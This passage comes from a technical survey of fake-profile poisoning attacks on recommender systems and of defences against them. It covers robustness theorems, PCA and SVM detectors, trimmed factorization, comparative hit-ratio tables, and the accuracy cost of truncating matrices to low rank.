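or a quarter of the average number of ratings per item. The average film in MovieLens 100K has 59 ratings, so 15 fakes are enough for the bound to permit a complete promotion, before even counting the price of guessing the blanks. A larger catalogue does not help. At a fixed density, the first term falls in proportion to 1/√m, but so does the RMSE that a complete promotion causes.

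Wang and Xu's simulation to check their theory has the same weakness. They multiplied two Gaussian random matrices to get a rank-10 table of 1,000 items and 1,000 users, then added fake profiles. Each targeted fake profile copied a random honest user's ratings, except that it rated two promoted items 1 and two demoted items −1. Mass attackers drew their ratings from a uniform distribution. Wang and Xu fitted the model with alternating least squares, which repeatedly solves for the user vectors with the item vectors fixed, then the reverse.

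As the number of fakes grew, the RMSE stayed small under the targeted attack and rose significantly under the mass attack. With few mass attackers, nearly all the error was in the fakes' own ratings, but with many, the error in honest users' ratings became comparable. Both results agree with the theory.

However, if the predictions for all four targets were wrong by the same amount for every user, the RMSE over 1,000 items would be only 6% of that amount. We would therefore expect a flat curve whether or not the targets moved, and Wang and Xu do not report predictions for the targets. The attack may also have been very mild, because entries in a table made this way are typically about 3.2 in size, so a rating of 1 or −1 is unremarkable unless they rescaled the table.

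### Distortion that fades as a user rates more

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study how much fake profiles change a recommender's predictions as one honest user rates products one after another. The recommenders they consider learn a probability distribution over complete lists of ratings and use it to predict the user's next rating from the ones already given.

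Yan and Van Roy's main theorem covers *linear* algorithms. An algorithm is linear if the distribution it learns from honest and fake profiles together is the weighted average of the distributions it would learn from each group alone. They show that these algorithms are exactly the kernel density estimators, which place a narrow probability distribution around each recorded profile and average these distributions.

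If a share γ of the profiles is fake and the user has rated j products, then

average distortion ≤ (1/j) · ln(1/(1 − γ))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they agree. The proof starts from the fact that the mixed distribution gives every list of ratings at least 1 − γ times the probability that the honest distribution gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the honest probability to the mixed one is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − γ)), and so is the divergence for all j ratings together. That divergence is the sum of the divergences of the successive predictions, so their average is at most ln(1/(1 − γ))/j.

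As an honest user adds ratings, it becomes clearer that the honest distribution describes him better than the fake one, so the algorithm gives the fake distribution less weight. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the root mean square change in the predictions is at most √(ln(1/(1 − γ))/(2j)), where γ is the fraction of profiles that are fake and j is the number of ratings the user has given. The change is below 0.05 after 22 ratings if 10% of profiles are fake, and after 139 if 50% are. This bound holds even if the fake profiles are coordinated and their creators know all the honest data and the algorithm.

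Nearest-neighbour methods have no such protection. In a counterexample by Yan and Van Roy, each honest profile has a matching fake profile that copies its ratings and fills in the missing ones with wrong ratings. The fakes remain among a user's nearest neighbours however many items the user rates, and the distortion stays at about 0.24.

They also tested the theory on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They treated 4,000 users as honest and added between 444 and 4,000 fake profiles, which gave the top rating to half of the films and realistic ratings to the rest. Distortion stayed below the theoretical limit for kernel density estimation and for naive Bayes, which models users as a mixture of types. The nearest-neighbour method showed much more distortion once users had rated many films.

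Matrix factorization was not among the algorithms tested, and it does not meet the definition of linearity. The two-item example with 100 honest users and ten fakes shows this. For a user who has rated only P, a rank-1 approximation of the honest rows alone gives the target T a score of 0, and one of the fake rows alone gives it 0.5. A linear algorithm would give the average of these scores weighted by the number of users, about 0.045, but the rank-1 approximation of the combined table gives 0.098. In general, two groups that each follow r patterns can need up to 2r patterns together, so a rank-r model cannot always fit both exactly.

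A weaker result holds for *asymptotically linear* algorithms, which approach the weighted average as the data grow. Yan and Van Roy place methods based on principal component analysis in this class, under certain assumptions about the data. These methods are closely related to truncated SVD, so this is probably the closest their theory comes to a low-rank defence. But the asymptotic result assumes that the fake profiles are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it no longer covers attackers who coordinate them.

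Even for linear algorithms, Yan and Van Roy stress that they give no guarantee for any particular product. The quantity ln(1/(1 − γ)) caps the total distortion over the whole sequence of predictions, and the bound allows all of it to fall on one product. A limit for a single product still follows, because the distortion of one prediction cannot exceed the total. With 10% fakes, the limit on its root mean square change is 0.23, and with 1% it is 0.07. This limit does not fall as the user rates more products.

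A change of 0.07 can matter a lot. Netflix offered a million dollars for reducing its prediction error by 0.024 on the same scale, and Yan and Van Roy suspect that such a small improvement was valuable because many films have nearly equal predictions.

### Recovering honest ratings exactly

An average can hide a promoted item, but exact recovery of the honest ratings cannot. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, prove that exact recovery is possible under certain conditions, even though the fakes may contain any ratings at all. (Users are the columns in their tables.)

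Their method first discards some ratings at random from users who have rated unusually many items, so that no fake gains influence by rating everything. It then splits the table into L, which should have low rank, and C, which should be zero for most users, by minimising

sum of L's singular values + λ · sum of the lengths of C's user profiles

while L + C matches all the remaining ratings. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. A profile that fits the common patterns can stay in L, and one that does not ends up in C.

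The theorem states that, with high probability, L contains every honest user's ratings exactly, blanks included, provided that enough cells are filled and

F / n ≤ c · p / ( (μr)^(3/2) · log³(m + n) )

In this bound, n is the number of honest users, p is the share of cells they have filled, and c is an unspecified constant. μ is 1 if the honest patterns are spread evenly over users and items, and larger if they are concentrated on a few.

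Suppose a table has 1,000 honest users and 1,000 items, with 6% of the cells filled, rank 10 and μ = 1. The theorem then permits about 0.004 · c fake users, so it does not cover even one unless c is above about 230. It also assumes that honest users' tastes have exactly rank r, with no noise, and that which items they rate is random.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit that no method can overcome, however much computing time it uses. For a square table, if

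F / n ≥ 2p / (μr)

then some attack makes any algorithm get the honest patterns wrong with a probability of at least 1/16. In the table above, this takes 12 fakes. The honest users in the proof belong to ten taste groups of 100, and about six members of each group have rated any given item. The fakes copy one group on every item except the target, where they give the opposite rating. Once they supply as many ratings of the target as the group's honest members do, nothing in the table reveals which ratings are genuine.

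In Wang and Xu's terms, this is a targeted attack with a single target, the kind they found factorization robust against. The two results are compatible because an error on one item barely affects RMSE. The limit applies only to methods that use ratings alone, so an operator with other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened, may still be able to tell the groups apart.

A second limit applies even without fake profiles: exact recovery can fail if p is at most μr · log(2n)/(2n), because some items then have no visible ratings from one of the taste groups. For a table as large as Gowalla's, with rank 10 and μ = 1, this threshold is about 0.39%. Only 0.3% of Gowalla's cells are filled, so no defence can guarantee exact recovery from data that sparse.

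In simulations, the method did much better than the theorem guarantees, particularly against uncoordinated fakes. Chen and colleagues recovered the ratings of 200 honest users mixed with 800 random, independent fakes in rank-4 tables that were 30% or 60% full. They also tested identical fakes that imitated an honest user's visible ratings and gave random ratings elsewhere. Against these fakes, their method had lower errors than ordinary matrix completion and tolerated more fakes when more cells were filled. These tables were 20% and 40% full, many times denser than most rating data.

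### Guarantees for recommendation lists

No published theorem seems to limit the target hit ratio of a low-rank recommender. The closest result is about recommendation lists and does not depend on low rank. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws many random subsets of users, trains a separate recommender on each, and has these recommenders vote on what to show. Fake profiles can change only the votes from subsets that contain them, and fewer fakes means fewer such subsets. The method works with any type of recommender, including matrix factorization.

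For each user, the method computes a minimum number of items that will stay in the list whatever ratings the fake profiles contain. This number falls as fake profiles are added and can reach zero if they make up a large share of users. When there is no attack, the vote has little effect on accuracy. With an item-based recommender on MovieLens 100K, 33.3% of the items in lists of ten were among the user's choices withheld for testing, compared with 33.1% for the same recommender trained once on all the data.

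Jia and colleagues restrict their claim to attacks on overall performance, and leave to future work a bound on how many users see a target item. If the theorem guarantees nine of the ten items recommended to a user, the target can still take the tenth place. The theorem would protect a user from promotion only if it guaranteed all ten, which it cannot do with their standard settings for MovieLens 100K, even against one fake profile.

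The theorem cannot guarantee that all ten items keep their places against even one fake profile. Each subset contains 200 of the 943 users, so any given user appears in about 21% of the subsets, and each recommender names one item for that user. Ten items therefore share at most 21% of the possible votes, so the item with the fewest votes gets no more than 2.1%. The guarantee requires that item to have more than 5.7%.

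## Low-rank methods that find or down-weight fake profiles

Plain truncation rebuilds every user's row from the same k patterns, whether the user is honest or not. An operator can instead use low-rank structure to decide whose ratings to trust. If a few patterns describe honest taste, a rating far from what they predict is suspect, and so is a group of users who resemble one another more than real people do. The operator can delete or down-weight the suspects and leave everyone else's ratings unchanged when training the recommender.

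Finding or down-weighting fake profiles spares most honest users the distortion of a rank cut. But it can miss fakes and flag real users with unusual tastes. Researchers therefore report both the share of fakes that a detector finds and its *precision*, the share of flagged users who are fake.

### Mehta's detector

Early detectors had low precision and needed a large amount of training data. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, looked for simpler methods that need no labelled examples. One of them, which Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, developed further, uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA normally treats the items as variables and the users as observations. Mehta's detector treats each user as a variable:

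1. Rescale each user's ratings to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the covariance between every pair of users, which after this rescaling is their correlation.
3. Find the principal components of the resulting user-by-user table. Each component has one coefficient per user, which measures how large a part that user plays in it.
4. For each user, add up the squared coefficients in the first few components.
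5. Flag the users with the smallest totals. The operator has to decide how many to flag.

These methods rely on the assumption that fake profiles generated the same way resemble one another and reflect little of the tastes real users share. Real users should therefore have large coefficients in the leading components, while fake profiles should cluster near zero.

The toy table of thrillers and comedies shows when this works. Suppose an attacker promotes comedy D with fake users who give it a 5, comedy C a 1 and both thrillers a 3. This profile has zero correlation with each of the four honest users. The strongest component among the honest users separates thriller fans from comedy fans. It has an eigenvalue of about 3.6, and each honest user has a squared coefficient of 0.22 to 0.28 in it. The fakes form a separate component, whose eigenvalue equals the number of fakes because their profiles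 are identical.

With two fakes, the honest component comes first, and both fakes have a coefficient of zero in it. A detector that uses only the first component flags them and nobody else. With four fakes, their component has an eigenvalue of 4 and becomes the first. The honest users now have coefficients of zero in the first component, so the detector flags them instead. The result also depends on how many components the detector uses. A detector that used two would miss even the two fakes, because they have nonzero coefficients in the second component, where everyone else has zero.

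More generally, s fakes that have a correlation of c with one another and none with honest users form a component with eigenvalue

1 + (s − 1)c

The detector catches them only while this number is smaller than the eigenvalues of the honest components it uses.

### Similar fakes and weak patterns

Mehta's premise is compatible with the argument for a rank cut, although profiles that resemble one another form a strong pattern, because both methods work only if the fakes' pattern comes after stronger ones. For Mehta's detector it must come after the first few components, but for the rank cut it must come after the k-th, and k was 3,500 or 5,000 on Gowalla. The pattern of 131 identical fakes with 50 visits each could easily lie outside the top three components there, where the detector might find it, but a cut at rank 3,500 is certain to keep most of it.

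Uncoordinated fakes, by contrast, form weak patterns that a rank cut can remove. They also have the small coefficients in the leading components that Mehta's detector requires, but so do honest users with rare tastes, and the detector cannot distinguish the two groups.

Normalisation also matters because it determines how much each profile contributes. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film in the system. Adding 50 such users to MovieLens 100K and replacing every rating with a 1 would give them 46% of the 1s in the table, and they would dominate its strongest patterns. Rescaling every row to the same length would cut their share of the total to 5%, since they are 50 of 993 users. Fake users with very few ratings, by contrast, count for more after rescaling. An attack can therefore sit in the strong patterns of the raw table and the weak ones of the rescaled table, or the reverse.

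Entezari and Papalexakis plotted Gowalla users on the first two components of an ordinary PCA, with items as variables, and saw the fake users stand apart. If the same fakes stood out as clearly on Mehta's components, Mehta's detector would rank them as the least suspicious users.

Hidano and Kiyomoto tested the PCA detector on MovieLens 1M in *Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning*. The table shows the share of fake profiles it found when there were 10% as many fake profiles as real users. In an *obfuscated attack*, all filler items are popular films with ratings drawn around the overall mean.

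| Attack | Fillers: 5% of films | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 1% | 37% | 71% |
| Average | 0% | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Bandwagon | 6% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Obfuscated | 0% | 11% | 69% | 72% |

At 10% fillers, the detector found most of the average and bandwagon fakes but missed most of the random and obfuscated ones. That fits Mehta's premise, because only the average and bandwagon fakes agree with one another about many films. The detector found almost nothing in the first column, which comes closest to the profiles a careful attacker would use, since the average real user in this dataset has rated about 4.5% of the films. The reversal in the toy example did not appear in these tests. At 10% fillers, detection mostly improved as the number of fakes grew from 5% to 20% of the real users.

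### A classifier trained on known fakes

An operator who already has examples of fake profiles can train a classifier on them instead of guessing where they will lie among the principal components. Entezari and Papalexakis trained a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups. A Gowalla profile has 14,000 entries, nearly all of them zero, and an SVM performs poorly on such data. They therefore first reduced each profile to its coordinates on a few principal components.

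They compared several kinds of boundary using ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. A second-degree polynomial boundary on 20 components found the most fakes, about 85% (roughly 111 of 131). The small number of components needed again suggests that these fakes are not faint.

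Removing the flagged users and retraining the recommender lowered the target hit ratio under attack from 0.1415 to 0.1095. The ratio was 0.1008 when the classifier was used on clean data, so the attack still added 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 without a defence. That is about the increase one would expect if some 20 fake profiles remained. Overall recall hardly changed.

The defence looks much less effective when measured by target recall. The attack raised recall by 0.0054 without the classifier and by 0.0049 with it, which would mean that removing 85% of the fakes undid only about a tenth of the promotion. That is hard to believe, and the recall figure without the classifier is also incompatible with the corresponding hit ratio, so the hit ratio is probably the better guide.

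The classifier needs labelled fakes from the attack it is meant to stop, and Entezari and Papalexakis acknowledge that an operator cannot collect examples of every attack in advance. They also consider it harmless to flag a real user by mistake. Such mistakes may not harm other users' recommendations, but a factorization model trained without a person's ratings has no embedding for that person. With 100 real users for every fake, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the real Gowalla users would remove 131 of them along with the 111 fakes.

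### Separating false ratings from low-rank taste

Detectors that rely on resemblance between fake profiles have little similarity to detect when many small attackers act independently, because the attackers choose different targets and construct their profiles in different ways. In *Unorganized Malicious Attacks Detection*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2016) describe online sellers who each buy a few false ratings against a competitor, and writers who hire a few readers to praise a book.

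Their method splits the table of ratings M into three parts:

M = X + Y + Z

X is honest taste and should have low rank. Y contains the amounts by which false ratings differ from honest ones, so it should be zero in nearly every cell. Z is ordinary noise, as when someone gives 5 stars to a film that deserves 4.8. The method chooses the parts that minimise

‖X‖\* + τ‖Y‖₁ − α⟨M, Y⟩ + (κ/2)‖Y‖²

while the three parts add up to the known ratings and the noise stays within a fixed budget. Here ‖X‖\* is the sum of X's singular values, as in the method of Chen and colleagues, and keeping it small favours few patterns. ‖Y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in Y, and keeping it small favours few false ratings.

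The term ⟨M, Y⟩, the sum of the cell-by-cell products of M and Y, helps distinguish false ratings from noise. With ratings centred to run from −2 to 2, a promoter gives a positive rating that is too high, so M and Y are both positive in that cell. For a demotion both are negative, while noise can have either sign. The last term, based on the sum of Y's squared entries, helps the algorithm converge. The constants τ, α and κ weight the terms.

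The algorithm updates one part at a time. To update X, it subtracts a constant from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero, a gentler version of the rank cut. It treats the individual cells of Y in the same way. Pang and colleagues set the threshold by assuming that a rating is malicious if it differs from the true one by more than three stars. The method flags every user with at least one non-zero entry in Y.

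They prove that the split recovers X and Y to within the noise budget, with high probability, under four conditions:

- X has a rank of at most a constant times n/(μ log² n) in an n-by-n table, where μ is again larger if the honest patterns are concentrated on a few users or items.
- The known ratings fill at least a tenth of the table.
- The known cells are a random sample.
- Each rating is false independently of the others, with a probability below some constant.

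The last condition allows far more false ratings than the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because a fixed share of all ratings may be false however large the table grows. But it applies to false ratings scattered at random, and a coordinated promotion puts them all in one column. MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M also have ratings in less than a tenth of their cells.

In their experiments, 20% of profiles were malicious. The first test combined random, average and bandwagon profiles, each of which promoted a randomly chosen film with an average rating below three stars. In the second, three quarters of the attackers were existing users "hired" to change one low rating to five stars. Pang and colleagues also collected 213 user profiles from the Chinese review site Douban, which had identified 35 of them as attackers. Each cell in the table gives the share of attackers found, followed by the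 precision.

| Method | MovieLens 100K, injected | MovieLens 100K, mostly hired | MovieLens 1M, injected | MovieLens 1M, mostly hired | Douban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 88%, 93% | 87%, 93% | 79%, 74% | 73%, 86% | 91%, 80% |
| Robust PCA | 42%, 91% | 66%, 80% | 56%, 34% | 39%, 64% | 47%, 54% |
| Reputation from factorization | 81%, 91% | 50%, 56% | 37%, 41% | 26%, 29% | 66%, 77% |
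| Mehta and Nejdl's PCA detector | 59%, 77% | 17%, 48% | 62%, 28% | 23%, 12% | 34%, 24% |

Robust PCA is a standard low-rank plus sparse method that lacks the term comparing signs. The reputation method predicts ratings by matrix factorization and flags users whose ratings differ from the predictions.

The PCA detector did worst when the attackers were mostly hired. On MovieLens 1M, its precision was 12%, lower than the 20% expected from flagging users at random. This makes sense because a hired user's profile is genuine except for one rating. Pang and colleagues say that the detector performs well only if attack profiles have more unrated items in common than normal profiles do. Hidano and Kiyomoto's results suggest that the relationship is more complicated, since detection improved as the fake profiles left fewer films unrated.

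The Douban result is valuable because its attackers were real. The method found 32 of the 35 and wrongly flagged eight other users, while the PCA detector found 12 and wrongly flagged 38. But the table is small, and ratings fill about 37% of it, a far larger share than in most rating data. The labels come from Douban's own detector, so the figures measure agreement with that detector, which may have missed some attackers.

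The MovieLens tests favour the method because they target films that most people dislike, where a five-star rating stands out. An attacker promoting a decent film could use fake ratings much closer to the genuine ones. Pang and colleagues measured only detection, so the effect on the target films' exposure is unknown.

### Robust and trimmed factorization

Another approach accounts for possible fake profiles during training. Ordinary matrix factorization minimises squared errors, so an error of three stars counts nine times as much as an error of one star. False ratings can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the embeddings.

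In 2007, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl proposed factorization with *M-estimators*, which replace the square with a function that grows more slowly for large errors. Huber's loss is the usual example. For an error e and a cutoff c, it is

ρ(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ c, and c|e| − c²/2 otherwise

Beyond the cutoff, a larger error has no more influence on the embeddings. With c = 1, a rating that is three stars off has the same influence as one that is one star off.

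*Least trimmed squares*, which Cheng and Hurley applied to factorization in 2010, goes further and ignores the worst-fitting ratings altogether. As *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* presents it, the loss is

Σ (rᵤᵢ − qᵢ·pᵤ)² + λ · (penalty on large embeddings)

where rᵤᵢ is user u's rating of item i, and pᵤ and qᵢ are their embeddings. The sum leaves out a fixed percentage of the ratings, those with the largest squared errors. Which ratings these are depends on the embeddings, so the selection changes during training.

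Both losses protect whatever pattern fits most of the data. Suppose a film has 25 ratings, some honest 2s and the rest fake 5s, and a model with no other information estimates a single score for it.

| Ratings | Squared error | Huber, c = 1 | 40% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 honest, 10 fake | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 honest, 15 fake | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Trimming removes the fakes completely when honest ratings are in the majority, but when fakes are in the majority it removes the honest ratings, and both robust losses give a worse answer than the ordinary loss. A few fakes can form a majority on unpopular items, which attackers often target. In MovieLens 100K, fakes equal to 1% of the real users outnumber the honest raters of any film with eight ratings or fewer. A full factorization model also learns from users' other ratings, so it may do better than this example, but only if those ratings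 distinguish the fakes from real users.

Hidano and Kiyomoto trim whole users and items. They expect fake users and the items these users rate to fit the model badly, so they minimise the squared errors and the penalty over a fixed number of retained users and a fixed number of retained items. The algorithm alternates between fitting the embeddings and choosing which users and items to keep. It also fits embeddings for the trimmed users and items, with the retained ones held fixed, so a wrongly trimmed user can still receive recommendations.

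With 5% fillers, this method found between 32% and 76% of the fakes, while the PCA detector found between 0% and 6% in the same tests. With 20% fillers, this method found at least 99%. Hidano and Kiyomoto describe it as needing no prior knowledge, but in their experiments they set the number of users to keep to the true number of honest users, and the number of items to trim to the number of filler items plus the one target. The second setting makes sense only if all the fakes used the same fillers, since 604 fakes with separate random choices would together have rated every film.

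An operator would not know either number. Because the method trimmed exactly as many users as there were fakes, it trimmed one honest user for every fake it missed. In the bandwagon attack with 5% fillers, it trimmed about 412 honest users.

### Tests against recent attacks

*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* compares several defences of matrix factorization by hit ratio, the share of users whose recommendation list includes a given promoted item, averaged over all promoted items. The fake profiles made up about 3% of users, each had as many ratings as an average user, and they promoted five unpopular items. The lists had 50 items, or 500 for the business-review dataset Yelp.

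Besides adversarial training and least trimmed squares, the comparison includes a method by Bampis and colleagues (2017) under the name "robust matrix factorization". It has little in common with M-estimators. It chooses a matrix U to minimise

‖Y − A(UUᵀY)‖²

where Y is the table of ratings and A sets every unrated cell to zero. Without A, the best UUᵀY would be exactly the truncated SVD of Y. The method is therefore close to a rank cut that fits only the known ratings, and nothing in the formula discounts outliers. The last column of the table shows the defence that the paper proposes, which briefly retrains the model on a user's nearest neighbours before it makes a recommendation.

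| Dataset and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Least trimmed squares | Low-rank projection | Retraining on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 0.950 | 0.348 | 0.374 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| MovieLens 100K, MixRand | 0.997 | 0.885 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 0.202 |
| MovieLens 1M, random | 0.976 | 0.029 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens 1M, MixRand | 1.000 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
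| FilmTrust, random | 0.690 | 0.256 | 0.107 | 0.864 | 0.108 |
| FilmTrust, MixRand | 0.900 | 0.794 | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.891 |
| Yelp, random | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.410 | 0.185 |
| Yelp, MixRand | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.575 | 0.170 |

MixRand, a 2023 attack, creates each fake profile by blending two users' ratings and then giving the target items the highest score. On Yelp, least trimmed squares stopped the random attack almost completely but did nothing against MixRand. It also failed against MixRand on MovieLens 1M and FilmTrust. This is roughly as expected, because the method looks for bad fits and blended profiles agree with honest users' tastes except on the targets.

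Trimming failed on MovieLens 1M even though there were few false target ratings to remove. About 181 fake profiles with five targets each contribute some 900 such ratings, less than 0.1% of the data, so trimming even 1% would remove them all if they had the largest errors. Presumably they did not, because an unpopular film had enough fake ratings for the model to learn them.

The low-rank projection did best of the older methods against MixRand, with a lower hit ratio than least trimmed squares on all four datasets. It also cut the hit ratio of a gradient-based attack on MovieLens 1M from 0.928 to 0.214, about as well as trimming did (0.197). These are among the better results for any method resembling a rank cut. But on FilmTrust, a small film dataset with 796 users, it made two attacks more successful, raising the hit ratio of the random attack from 0.690 to 0.864 and that of the average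 attack from 0.565 to 0.851. The paper does not explain these increases.

Small differences in these figures mean little. On MovieLens 100K, trimming gave hit ratios of 0.199, 0.200 and 0.199 against three different attacks. There were five target films, so the most likely explanation is that one was recommended to nearly every user and the other four to none. A gap of 0.2 between two defences may therefore be due to a single film.

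In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested PCA detection against attacks designed to work on recommenders the attacker has never seen. Their method, SharpAP, shifts the surrogate model's parameters, within a small limit, in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the fake profiles against this worst case. It can be added to other attacks, including that of Tang and colleagues.

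They injected fake profiles equal to 1% of the users of MovieLens 1M and compared three defences. The first uses PCA to detect and remove fake profiles, the second adds protective fake users to the training data, and the third is the refined adversarial training of Zhang and colleagues. The table shows target hit ratios for lists of ten recommendations.

| Attack and recommender | No defence | PCA detection | Protective fake users | Refined adversarial training |
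|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, BPR | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
| The same with SharpAP, BPR | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
| Tang and colleagues, LightGCN | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| The same with SharpAP, LightGCN | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |

Xie and colleagues also tested two other attacks, each with and without SharpAP. Across all twelve combinations of attack and recommender, PCA detection lowered the hit ratio by 1% to 13%, protective fake users lowered it by 2% to 15%, and refined adversarial training by 3% to 19%.

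These percentages slightly understate the defences' effect, because some users would be recommended the target items even without an attack. Xie and colleagues report that the attack by Tang and colleagues raised the hit ratio on BPR by 16%, which implies a hit ratio of about 0.0108 without an attack. Relative to that value, PCA detection undid about a quarter of the SharpAP attack's effect on BPR, and refined adversarial training undid nearly half.

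The reductions from PCA detection are also small compared with the variation between runs. Xie and colleagues report spreads of 0.002 to 0.003 for these attacks and recommenders with lists of 20, while the largest of the twelve reductions, measured with lists of ten, was 0.0019. But all twelve comparisons showed a reduction, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

In a plot of LightGCN's user embeddings, the fakes of Tang and colleagues formed tight clusters, while those made with SharpAP were scattered among real users. Xie and colleagues think this is why SharpAP survives the defences. But PCA detection lowered the hit ratio of the clustered fakes by only 1% on LightGCN, compared with 7% for the scattered ones, the opposite of what their explanation would lead us to expect. Fakes that cluster in a model's embeddings apparently need not have small coefficients in the leading components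 of the ratings. The SVM of Entezari and Papalexakis found 85% of the fakes produced by the same basic attack, but it was tested on Gowalla and trained on labelled examples.

PCA detection did better against attacks aimed at one group of users. The attacker tried to show popular films to women but not to men, and Xie and colleagues measured the difference between the two groups' hit ratios. For BPR, this difference was 0.0112 on clean data and 0.0362 under the SharpAP version of Tang and colleagues' attack. PCA detection reduced it to 0.0254, undoing 43% of the attack's effect, while the protective fake users did slightly worse, at 0.0279. Over the twelve combinations, PCA detection undid between 8% and 59% of the effect.

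## What a rank cut costs in accuracy

Unlike a detector, a rank cut of the whole matrix changes every user's row, so it affects honest users even when nobody is attacking. Their recommendations can become more or less accurate, depending on how much of the discarded variation was noise and how much reflected their tastes.

Hong and colleagues describe two kinds of error in click data. Users may have clicked on something they disliked, or may never have clicked on something they would enjoy. A chance click rarely matches what similar users did, so it contributes mostly to weak patterns, and a rank cut shrinks its value. The cut also gives a blank cell a positive value if similar users clicked on that item. Both changes can improve recommendations.

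Suppose a pattern accounts for 100 units of the matrix's squared entries, 30 from lasting taste and 70 from chance. Dropping it removes more chance than taste, so predictions will probably improve. If 70 units came from taste and 30 from chance, predictions would probably get worse. A moderate cut removes patterns that are mostly chance, and a severe one also removes real but rare preferences.

Hong and colleagues found that their truncated-SVD recommender lost accuracy when its rank was too high, and that the full-rank model EASE overfitted in a similar way. When they weakened the penalty that keeps EASE from copying its input, the error on recorded clicks fell, but the hit ratio was lowest at the weakest penalty they tried.

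Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, recommended items directly from low-rank approximations of tables of music and film data. Recall was highest near rank 32 and fell at higher ranks, which they attribute to overfitting. Part of that fall was inevitable, because at full rank the rebuilt table equals the recorded one, so every item a user has not tried scores 0 and those items cannot be ranked.

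A recommender trained on the rebuilt table doesn't have this problem, since at full rank it performs as it would without a defence. A peak at rank 32 in direct predictions is therefore weak evidence about the best rank for a defence applied before training. On Gowalla, cutting to rank 3,500 before training lowered overall recall by about 14%.

### Why sparse data need many patterns

Hong and colleagues justify truncation by assuming that some singular values are large, the rest are much smaller, and the noise is in the smaller ones. The singular values of sparse click data seldom separate this clearly. The average Gowalla user has 42 visits among 14,000 places. If visits were spread evenly, two such users would share 42 × 42/14,000, or about 0.13 places, so most pairs would have no places in common.

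Two rows are at right angles if they have no nonzero entries in the same columns. If all rows were at right angles to each other and equally long, all singular values would be equal, and keeping a quarter of the patterns would keep a quarter of the sum of the squared entries. Real data lie between this extreme and a table with a few dominant patterns.

If Gowalla's 550,000 visits were scattered at random over the same table, random-matrix theory implies that the strongest 3,500 patterns would account for about 65% of the sum of the squared entries, and the strongest 5,000 for about 80%. Reaching 90% would take about 6,700 of the 13,100 patterns. Real users' visits overlap more than random ones, especially in popular places, so the real singular values should fall faster.

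In a table of zeros and ones, this share is also the average value, after the cut, of the cells that held a 1. The rebuilt values in those cells add up to the sum of the retained squared singular values. In the random table at rank 3,500, a recorded visit would fall from 1 to 0.65 on average. Visits that match none of the retained patterns would fall much further, and a recommender trained on the result would barely learn from them.

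Predicting well takes far fewer patterns than rebuilding the data. Tang and colleagues reached a recall of 0.2885 on Gowalla, for lists of 50 recommendations, with embeddings of 128 numbers. Their model only has to rank places for each user. Unlike a truncated SVD, it can also give recorded visits more weight than the blanks, which fill over 99% of the table.

### Who bears the loss

An average loss of 14% could mean that everyone loses 14%, or that a fifth of users lose 70% and the rest lose nothing. Entezari and Papalexakis do not break their results down by user or item, but their overall hit ratio is slight evidence of how the loss is spread. At rank 3,500 on clean data, it fell from 0.7590 to 0.7117, so about 620 more users were recommended none of their hidden places.

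Liu and colleagues examined the loss item by item. Their LastFM data record how often 1,867 users played 1,529 artists, with each count divided by the user's total. They also used a table of 6,040 users and 1,200 films from MovieLens 1M, with a 1 wherever a user had rated a film. They replaced missing values with 0 and applied PCA without subtracting column averages, which makes it the same as a truncated SVD.

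As components are added, the squared error of the whole table falls quickly at first and then slowly, but the errors for individual artists do not follow this curve. Halving the error took an average of 78 components for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. The error for one artist, Claudia Leitte, fell below 20% of its starting value only after more than 1,000 components.

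Popular artists had a different problem. The cut predicts user i's value for item j as a weighted sum of the user's recorded values:

x̂ᵢⱼ = Σₗ Pⱼₗ · xᵢₗ

Here P = VVᵀ, where V contains the item sides of the retained patterns, and Pⱼₗ measures how much item l contributes to the prediction for item j. For many popular artists, Pⱼⱼ was already close to 1 at low ranks, so the prediction for such an artist is little more than the user's recorded value. This reproduces the data accurately, but it gives no reason to recommend the artist to a user who has never played their music. Liu and colleagues call this specialisation, because a component represents one artist instead of a taste that several artists share.

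They prove that both problems can occur together in an extreme form. Their theorem concerns a table of zeros and ones in which the number of users, n, grows faster than the number of items. M items are popular, and their columns differ enough that all M singular values of the popular part grow at least as fast as √n. Every other item has at most K users, however large the table becomes. If the cut keeps exactly M patterns, P approaches a table with a 1 on the diagonal for each popular item and zeros everywhere else.

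The gap between P and this limit scales with K times the number of items, divided by n. The bound is uninformative for Gowalla because it has more places than users. The theorem also requires one retained pattern for every popular item, since with fewer, some popular items would have to share a pattern.

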